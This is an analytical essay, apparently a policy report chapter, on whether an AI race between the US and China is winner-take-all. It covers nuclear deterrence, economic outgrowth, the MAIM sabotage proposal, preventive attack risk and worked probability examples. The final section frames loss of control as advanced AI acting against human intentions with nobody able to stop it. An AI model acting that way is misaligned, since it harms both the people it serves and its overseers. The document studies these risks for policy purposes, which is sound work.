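One argument for a faster approach is that it leaves fewer years in which a disastrous misjudgement could happen. Suppose each year of uncertainty carries a 3 per cent chance of one. The total chance is 46 per cent over 20 years and 9 per cent over three. If haste made each year four times as dangerous, the three-year total would be 32 per cent, still lower than the 20-year total. At ten times as dangerous it would be 66 per cent, and the slower approach would be safer. The two approaches are equally risky when haste makes each year about six times as dangerous.

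Miles Brundage, who wrote the next chapter in the collection, gives reasons to think that haste could be that costly. Companies in a close race cut corners. He notes that they now often give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas some once held models back for months. He also notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow weaker safeguards if rivals drop theirs. He expects the pace of change itself to cause international crises as well.

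Kreps's argument depends even more on visibility than on speed. She assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress, through published tests and compute footprints, to adjust their expectations. She concedes that a state that is open about its progress may be worse off if its rival hides, and that China might prefer secrecy. But the fastest kind of takeoff, a software explosion inside a company, is also the hardest to see.

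Her Cold War example also supports the case for visibility. The most dangerous years gave way to calmer ones after both sides had a second-strike capability and satellites to count missiles, and neither change came from finishing the race sooner.

Knowing more about a rival's AI progress is also reassuring only if the news is tolerable. If Beijing held the winner-take-all belief and could see that an American laboratory was six months from superhuman AI, it would correctly conclude that it had six months to act. Kreps treats AGI as shared infrastructure and does not expect one country to be able to use it to dominate the rest, so her argument is strongest for governments that have already rejected the belief.

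She wrote in 2025 and assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. That looks long given the progress made in 2026, and the ambiguous period may be short whatever governments choose. Her proposals to audit hardware, track compute and record energy use would be useful at any speed of progress, because faster detection would give governments more time to decide and respond. They would help most if progress towards AGI were also slow.

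## Whether a lead in AI would become lasting dominance

Even if one country's AI pulled far ahead before its rival could respond, the winner would take all only if its government could turn better AI into power over that rival and keep that power permanently. The rival's nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that it could.

### The nuclear obstacle

A state can keep its second-strike capability without matching its rival's arsenal or economy if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

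In a chapter on AGI in the RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons made military strength less decisive. Before them, the bigger and more skilful side usually won a war between great powers. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. North Korea has 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but little power to coerce it on issues it cares about.

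To dominate a nuclear rival, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons in a surprise attack, cut them off from the people who order their launch, or shoot them down after launch.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, but the search would still be very hard. It covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and submarines are getting quieter while the oceans get noisier. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could suffer catastrophic retaliation. Missile trucks are easier to find because AI is good at spotting vehicles in huge numbers of satellite images. But their owners can respond with netting, decoys and faster driving, none of which requires advanced AI.

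Defenders do not always respond in time. For parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in one attack.

Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to find and hit warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and cheap decoys can draw interceptors away from them. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A nuclear state can also bypass these defences, as Russia hopes to do with a long-range nuclear torpedo.

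A surprise attack and missile defences would work better together than separately. China has about 600 warheads, according to the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. Suppose an attack destroyed 99 per cent of them, China launched the remaining six, and interceptors had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. The attacker would have about a 53 per cent chance of avoiding any hit. If the attack destroyed only 95 per cent, leaving 30 warheads, that chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

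Cyberattacks on command systems are the hardest threat to judge, because governments keep their weaknesses and defences secret. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the captain to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

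### Fearon's case and the replies

Fearon concludes that AGI, a term he uses to include superintelligence, will not overturn mutual vulnerability. His main reason is that an attack would require many things to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that every step worked would be only 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent reliability, it would be about 90 per cent. An attacker might tolerate some failures, but Fearon doubts that even a superhuman AI could estimate the odds, since it would have no record of similar attacks to learn from. A president who ordered the attack would therefore be risking the country on a forecast that nobody could check.

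He also objects to debating AI as though it had no limits, which he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, no defence would be worth building, and racing would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He accepts that reliable mind control of leaders and officers would defeat deterrence, but thinks nuclear weapons might then be a minor part of the problem.

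However, a method is not improbable just because no one has imagined it. A strategist in 1930 who listed every way for one aircraft to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a general version of this objection to people who expect AI to change the world slowly. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and eventually become so capable that sceptics' calculations about what it cannot do will be irrelevant.

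The objection is a good reason to doubt Fearon's flat prediction, but not to think that a disarming attack is likely, because nobody can foresee future methods of defence either. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects AI to help hide weapons as well as find them, through better decoys and deception, and thinks that any decisive lead in this contest could be fleeting. Part of Fearon's argument also applies to methods of attack that nobody has thought of yet, because a leader would have to trust any method to work the first time, against a rival with every reason to prepare.

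*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more specific case that deterrence could fail. Pimpale argues that a disarming attack has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s by doing most of the engineering and paperwork. He uses a Cold War measure, the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the defender can afford to outbuild the attacker.

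That example depends on the interceptor's price falling a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would only make it as cheap as the missile, before counting decoys. Even a tenfold cut looks difficult, judging by Pimpale's figures from two rocket companies. Research and overheads make up about half of one company's costs and 70 per cent of the other's, so AI that did all that work for free would make rockets two to three times cheaper. The rest of the cut would have to come from factory labour, materials and components, though he argues that components would get much cheaper too. The rival's costs would also have to stay high. If China used its own AI to cut the price of a missile to $200,000, even a $1 million interceptor would cost five times as much as the missile.

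Deterrence may depend on whether a threatened state can adapt as quickly as AI progress turns into military advantage. Winter-Levy expects dangerous windows to open if it cannot. Most ways of threatening an arsenal are visible, such as new satellites or interceptors, so a rival has time to respond. But if a country got better at analyzing intelligence it already collects, there would be no such visible signs, and a rival might not know that its weapons had become easier to find.

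*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* likewise argues that a nuclear arsenal mainly buys time to build a more resilient one, and that this time is much more useful to a country with advanced AI than to one without it. The post concludes that the United States could "Probably not" undermine China's deterrent, but gives a less confident answer for Russia, which has almost no AI industry.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds AGI first. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world. If AI threatens it, frightened states will protect it by dangerous means, such as letting more officers order a launch or building automatic launch systems. Trying to break deterrence would therefore be reckless. This does not refute the winner-take-all belief, because Goldstein and Salib accept that a country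 left with the only working arsenal could dictate terms to everyone else.

Goldstein and Salib also point out that nuclear deterrence leaves much unprotected. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States did not have enough at stake to risk a nuclear war. A country with far better AI might win one conventional war of this kind after another. If the United States lost the AI race, they expect that it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

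The country leading in AI could also make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear threat. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that this is risky because nobody can predict which demand would go too far.

### Outgrowing the rival

A country might try to dominate by growing much faster than everyone else, without threatening anyone's arsenal. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a world in which growth keeps accelerating after AGI, because a larger economy can build more machines to do more work. The ratio between two economies stays constant if they grow at the same steady rate, but it widens if each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country starts with an output of 100 and another with 80. When the leader reaches 1,000, the follower will be at 286, and when the leader reaches 10,000, the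 follower will be at 385.

Trade and copying make it harder for a lead in AI to become lasting dominance. Countries that trade share their growth, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and could not outgrow a bloc of everyone else, but together with its allies it produces more than half.

Followers can also copy technology that the leader had to invent. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and the factories that AI improved would stay there. To prevent copying, Washington would have to block profitable sales by its own companies and accept slower growth for a while. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest if it made such an effort, but is unsure that it would. It thinks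 the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their controls on AI chips. That gives Beijing a reason to see the present controls as a first step.

One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying will be too slow because spies and leakers work at human speed. On this view, a country years, or perhaps only months, ahead in an intelligence explosion could outgrow the others before they caught up, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

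*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models when a lead fades and when it compounds. The model follows two rival economies and the gaps between them in technology, use of AI and hardware. Self-improving AI can widen the gaps, but so can two slower processes. Wider use of AI produces data that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, copying and the slow pace of investment closed the gap. In others, even a modest lead grew into extreme economic dominance.

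The simulations also suggest that a follower does much better by responding while the gap is small. Later efforts rarely work against a lead that comes from an intelligence explosion, though they can still delay or prevent one that comes from investment. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that developers can deploy it reliably. Both assumptions may exaggerate AI's economic effects.

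### Factories, adoption and uneven progress

An economic lead from AI would depend on factory production. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers, and that fully automated robot factories could then double in number about once a year. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on American industry to estimate a similar doubling time for a fully automated economy.

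Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* describes a much slower start. Robot production now doubles every three years on average, and it cannot grow much faster until companies build new factories. A shortage of one precision component limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond, so these figures are better evidence of a delay than of a lasting limit.

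Even yearly doubling would not quickly produce an overwhelming lead. If two equal economies began doubling every year, the one that started two years earlier would be four times as large. It would need a head start of more than three years to be ten times as large, and about ten years to match the thousandfold advantage with which the United States has failed to subdue North Korea. Fearon thinks AI could help a country win wars over territory that neither side considers vital, but new weapons also need production lines, training, doctrine and agreement among many people with conflicting interests.

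In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive at different times in different fields. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making are too complex for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI helps, people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods, which can take years. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the others.

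The test results so far fit his prediction that progress will be uneven. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models at one kind of coding and trailed them badly at hacking. But uneven progress could still be dangerous if a country got far ahead in the fields that threaten a rival's arsenal. Gradual progress helps only if each step takes long enough for a rival to respond. Mazarr's timescale is much longer than the one believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

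In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, takes a similar view of the present competition. He argues that the United States and China are competing in several fields at once and may each lead in some of them. American companies lead in models and, by a wider margin, in computing power. China could lead in spreading cheaper models around the world and in putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl thinks "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" is the most plausible result. He and Mitre count at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

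Kahl's forecast depended partly on Washington's December 2025 decision to let China buy better chips, and the American government has since tightened access again. He also describes AI that still depends on human workers and engineers. A believer could reply that a country with superhuman AI could use it to overtake its rival in robotics too. The division Kahl describes therefore makes a clear winner unlikely for now, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could do most research and engineering.

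### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–49

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had the atomic bomb. The bomb had helped force Japan's surrender and may have reassured Western Europe, but it did not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that year, the United States and its allies supplied the city by air for almost a year until Moscow lifted the blockade.

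Reluctance to start a nuclear war was part of the reason, but the nuclear monopoly also gave American leaders less power than it seemed to. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs. It could have devastated Soviet cities, but it could not have been sure of stopping the Soviet bomb programme without a long ground war.

The American nuclear monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan in August 1949. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb was possible, and spies had supplied details of the American design. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. According to the Modern War Institute, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test, but some senior American officials refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence.

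An AI monopoly could be stronger than the early US monopoly on atomic bombs. Advanced AI could speed up its own development, whereas atomic bombs did not help scientists design better ones. The leader could also run as many copies of its AI as its chips allowed, while early bombs were scarce.

Other differences would make an AI monopoly harder to hold. Companies do much of the work and want to sell the results, and Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. There would also be no equivalent of the paper filters that detected the first Soviet nuclear test, so the rival might not know that a monopoly had begun, and the leader might not know when it had ended.

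### The weaker claim, and what a partial lead would mean

The claim that a lead in AI would turn into domination is less convincing than the claim that domination would last. To dominate China, the United States would have to use AI to defeat China's nuclear deterrent. China can strengthen that deterrent fairly cheaply, and would have time to do so unless AI progress is extremely fast. Lasting dominance is unlikely if the leader has only better technology or a larger economy, as the US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 suggests. But a country that had disarmed its rival could also stop it from rebuilding its weapons or developing advanced AI. The dominant country would have to remain willing to do this for decades, through changes of government, but its rival could do little to end the arrangement.

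A partial lead could still alarm the weaker side. American nuclear policy has long aimed to limit damage to the United States by threatening the other side's weapons, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Chinese planners might think that AI had made it possible for the United States to limit its losses that much. They would then have reason to expect Washington to take greater risks over Taiwan, even though no president could count on the country escaping unharmed.

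Beijing could respond by building more warheads, launching at the first warning of attack or giving more officers the authority to fire. Each would protect its deterrent but increase the risk of an accidental war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close the technology is. If so, American talk of AI that could neutralise an arsenal might lead China to take these measures long before such AI existed.

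In the worked example, an agreement is easier to keep when a lead would be partial than when it would be decisive, but it is still not easy. Suppose a government sees a one-in-four chance that the leader would dominate completely, and otherwise values first place at 60 and second place at 40. On average, first place is worth 70 to it and second place 30. It will keep a deal if it thinks the chance of its rival noticing cheating in time is more than about 62 per cent. That threshold is 44 per cent for a government that rules out complete domination, about 71 per cent for one that thinks it as likely as not, and 80 per cent for one that is certain of it.

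## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If superhuman AI could make one country dominant, a country that is falling behind has a reason to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this incentive to keep the peace. They expect powerful states to threaten sabotage against any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, and they think the threat could prevent such attempts even between states that do not trust each other. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without suffering ruinous retaliation.

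### What each side threatens

The threat is aimed at work that could give one country a sudden, very large lead. The main example is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human direction.

The threatened acts escalate in steps. A state would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. If its rival still refused to stop, it would threaten things unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down and shows the attacker whether the milder steps are enough.

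Most of the ladder relies on what strategists call deterrence by denial, in which a state gives up because it expects to fail, while the top relies on deterrence by punishment, in which a state expects to end up worse off even if it succeeds. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draws this distinction in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and notes that denial is usually more stable than punishment, but only if failure is almost guaranteed.

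Delaney separates two claims in the proposal. One is a prediction that great powers will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it. The other is that they should make the standoff more stable, and that developing AI slowly under mutual threat is the safest realistic path.

### Striking first instead of striking back

Under MAD, a country can own as many weapons as it likes and its rival responds only if it uses them, whereas under MAIM the rival acts while the country is still building its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference, calling MAIM a form of preemption and comparing it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is weaker for the United States and China because both have nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, and Iran had none.

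Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM lacks them or may lack them. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival's project has become too dangerous |
| Visibility | Missiles in flight, seen in time to respond | Large buildings, and whatever spies can learn about the work inside |
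| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Its AI project, unless the conflict spreads |
| Shared understanding | Decades old | Barely begun |

The size of the loss matters a great deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable a prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

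Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. If I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must be worth 1,020 when the strike has an even chance of working, and 9,100 when it has a one in ten chance. The paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI, because a country that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely. The threshold for racing therefore stays the same however bad the catastrophe would be. MAIM gives countries a further reason not to race, but unless the conflict spreads, they risk losing only the project.

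In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage is enough to deter a country. They argue that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that carries on and is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on.

The earlier worked example supports them. A secret head start was worth 90 if the rival didn't notice, keeping the deal was worth 50 and an open race was worth 40. If sabotage only put both countries back where they started, with some money wasted, it might leave the cheat with 45. Because that is better for the cheat than the race, the chance of catching and stopping the cheat would have to be above 89 per cent, instead of 80, to deter cheating.

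But sabotage can also work faster than a race. In the earlier example of warning time, a government needed two months to decide and six to restart its own programme, so it had to notice a breakout within four months. If it had an attack ready, it could notice as late as the tenth month. Its inspectors or spies would need about a 20 per cent chance of detecting the breakout each month, compared with 33 per cent before. However, if sabotage failed more than one time in nine and the attacker could not try again, even certain detection would not deter a cheat.

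### Why the threat needs the belief

Deterrence by threat of sabotage does not require the two governments to agree that AI is dangerous in itself. Officials in Beijing could dismiss warnings about losing control of AI and still want to stop an American superintelligence, but only if they feared what the United States would do with its lead.

Suppose a government discovers a rival's secret project too late to catch up by racing. If it expects the winner to take all, doing nothing is worth 10 to it, as in the earlier example. Sabotage would raise that to 45 but might start a war, which we can value at −500, so the government should attack if the risk of war is below about 6 per cent. If it instead expected first place to be worth 60 and second place 40, doing nothing would be worth 42 and sabotage still 45, so it should attack only if the risk was below about half of one per cent. A government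 that doubts the winner-take-all belief therefore has almost no reason to carry out the threat, and a rival that knows of those doubts has little reason to take it seriously.

MAIM is therefore probably weak today. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that neither country seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which defeat was not imminent. Trump's talk of winning has grown louder since then, but Beijing's plans still do not reflect a winner-take-all belief.

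If the winner-take-all belief spread, the threat of sabotage would become more credible, but countries would also have stronger reasons to race. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should try to raise China's concern about superintelligence. If they succeeded, Beijing would be more willing to sabotage an American project, but it would also have more reason to start a secret one of its own.

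### Delaney's three premises

Delaney rewrites the prediction as three claims, each assuming the previous ones are true. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. He also thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
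2. China will act on this, and its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

Delaney counts China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. He expects China to spy on American laboratories effectively and to see an intelligence explosion coming, if the explosion takes months or years. If it were much faster, China might notice too late, and if it were much slower, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. But he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Spies can also report what a laboratory is doing without anyone foreseeing the result. Even a superintelligence would have trouble disabling every nuclear weapon.

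His 70 per cent depends largely on Chinese opinion changing, as he expects China's awareness to grow greatly in the coming years. Someone who gave more weight to the present evidence about Beijing might put the premise at 30 per cent, which would cut the total to about 11 per cent.

The second premise depends on how much China would risk for its sovereignty. Delaney thinks it would risk a lot, since the United States has sometimes overthrown governments it opposed and could not make a binding promise to leave China alone. As a partial remedy, he suggests that Washington could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same rule, but he doubts that Washington would want to constrain itself so tightly. China's main reasons to hold back are the fear of retaliation and the hope of staying close behind without a fight. Attacks on another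 country's civilian AI projects would also break with normal practice, though Delaney thinks they would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

On the third premise, he argues that the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI, which would make a settlement easier for Washington to accept. But American hawks could portray any concession as weakness. Washington might also think Beijing was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

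Delaney treats the three estimates as largely independent, but he acknowledges one important link. If China expects the United States to hit back hard, it is less likely to act, so a lower estimate for the third premise should also lower the second. Conversely, if Washington expected to back down, it might never race openly, and the threat would have worked without anyone carrying it out.

His 25 per cent estimate is for a delay, which might not last. He thinks a standoff could last for years only if each country could check that the other had no secret project. MAIM would therefore still need much of the inspection that a treaty would.

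### Where the line is, and who can see it

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI lacks the obvious trigger that nuclear deterrence has, so a country could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough line. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far.

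The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing, because everyone can see a national blackout, while the automation of AI research is harder to see. By Anthropic's own figures, AI has not yet crossed a line drawn at full autonomy. It might not cross that line even when it did 90 per cent of the work, although research could by then be moving very fast. Abecassis similarly argues that waiting for AI that can automate research means reacting at the last possible moment. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to do such research, is also difficult because that ability comes with general progress in programming, and developers can improve a model a good deal after training it. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, around chip factories or large concentrations of compute, where outsiders can see it, though he accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

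Even a clear line cannot deter a rival if nobody can tell when the rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Rehman and colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of attempting a breakout in a given year. Intelligence services detect 90 per cent of real attempts, but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. About two in three alarms would then be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

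Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that MAIM would at least provide agreed warnings, gradual steps and inspections. They also note that most AI companies have weak security, so foreign spies can already learn a lot. They have a good point that governments would be afraid without MAIM, but a declared policy of sabotage would add to the danger, because each government would have plans and weapons ready and officials whose job was to recommend using them.

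*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line until it has the inspectors it needs to detect the crossing. The state would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and its rival would have good reason to resist the blackmail.

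### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Rehman and colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis thinks that milder attacks would only delay AI development, since a company can restore a saved copy of a model, and an attack on its hardware would probably reach only part of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

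Delaying a rival may be more useful than he allows, at least to a country close behind. The best Chinese models are perhaps three to six months behind American ones, so sabotage that delayed American laboratories by six months could let China catch up. But the United States would have good reason to do the same to China, and its larger stock of chips would help it recover.

A country could also make its projects harder to attack by putting them underground or spreading training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that anyone could do this quickly, because the largest data centres need billions of dollars of hardware and give off too much heat to hide easily. Protection would also take money and time away from research, and other governments could see it as a sign of hostile intent.

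The proposal therefore asks states to deliberately leave their AI projects open to attack. Delaney says that its supporters should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest protection against hackers. But weak security would also make it easier for criminals or third countries to steal the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if countries instead protected their projects well enough to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

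### The danger of war

The most serious objection to any such attack is that both countries have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might be deterred from attacking American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as proof that vague warnings work. If they are right, such a threat also protects the AI projects that other countries must be able to sabotage for MAIM to work.

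Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply, which is that China could start low on the escalation ladder, with a minor cyberattack instead of missiles. Cyberattacks between the two countries are already common, and a minor one leaves time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect ideas about acceptable behaviour to change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this better describes trying to dominate everyone else with superintelligence. But whether an attack leads to war depends on how the target sees it, and an American president whose data centres were burning might not accept that China was only defending itself.

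### When a preventive attack is likely

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and MAIM amounts to a standing threat of such an attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied when the prospect of AGI might lead to preventive attacks. They looked at four factors: the shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable.

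The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, and expect the first country to keep its lead, a view very close to the winner-take-all belief. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that explaining the full power of advanced AI to political leaders may make them more willing to attack. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, leaders will think they have time to catch up and will have less reason to fight.

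Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Burdette and three other RAND researchers also reach it in an article on six ways AI could cause a war. RAND summarised the article in November 2025.

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to use force to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One likely reason is that a country that already had AGI would know how valuable it was, while a country trying to prevent a rival's monopoly would have to decide whether to fight based on a forecast. MAIM assumes that the country behind will keep the two roughly equal by threatening the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger is that the leader will attack the country behind to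 preserve its advantage.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that Washington risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion was clearly under way in the other country. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government unwilling to bomb a data centre in its rival's homeland might still take greater risks over Taiwan if it thought chips would decide the race.

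### Riding out the race

Mazarr and Mueller, who had criticised MAIM together, each went on to help develop an alternative. Mazarr's, "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that such promises would not be enough alone, and they would be weakest when the winner-take-all belief was strongest. He therefore adds better intelligence, enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind, and above all protection for AI sites and society. He aims to restore each side's confidence that it could survive an attack and respond, which he sees as the real source of nuclear peace.

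In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller address the danger of a race driven by the winner-take-all belief. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Their aim is for the United States to avoid disaster whichever country gets ahead.

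Protecting data centres reassures a government that fears attack, but it can alarm one that fears being dominated by a rival. Supporters of MAIM want data centres left exposed so that no country can safely pursue dominance, while Frelinger and Mueller want them protected so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Burdette and Demelash also support protection, because dispersed and hardened sites make a preventive attack harder. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

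Better defences against AI-enabled weapons avoid this problem because they make losing the race less bad. If they changed the values of first and second place to 70 and 30, as in the earlier example of a partial lead, a deal would survive with weaker inspection. A government that discovered a breakout too late would also have less reason to attack, since the highest risk of war it should accept would fall from about 6 per cent to 2.

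## Fear of losing control of AI as a reason not to race

Sabotage deters a country from pursuing a secret AI project only if its rival discovers the project and is willing to attack it. Losing control of the project, so that advanced AI acts against human intentions and nobody can stop it, would harm both countries even if the rival never discovered the project. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose it. The state's rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, but the state itself fears only losing control.

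*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by how severe and lasting the harm is. A government that expected to win everything would put up with expensive accidents that its engineers could fix, so only the risk of strict loss of control is likely to change its mind about racing.

### Adding catastrophe to the worked example

In the worked example, an equal deal is worth 50 and cheating on it is worth 90 − 50*d*, where *d* is the chance that the rival notices in time. Suppose that breaking the deal also brings a chance *p* of losing control, whether the race is secret or open. If a government rates loss of control at 0, as bad as subordination, cheating is worth

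(1 − *p*) × (90 − 50*d*)

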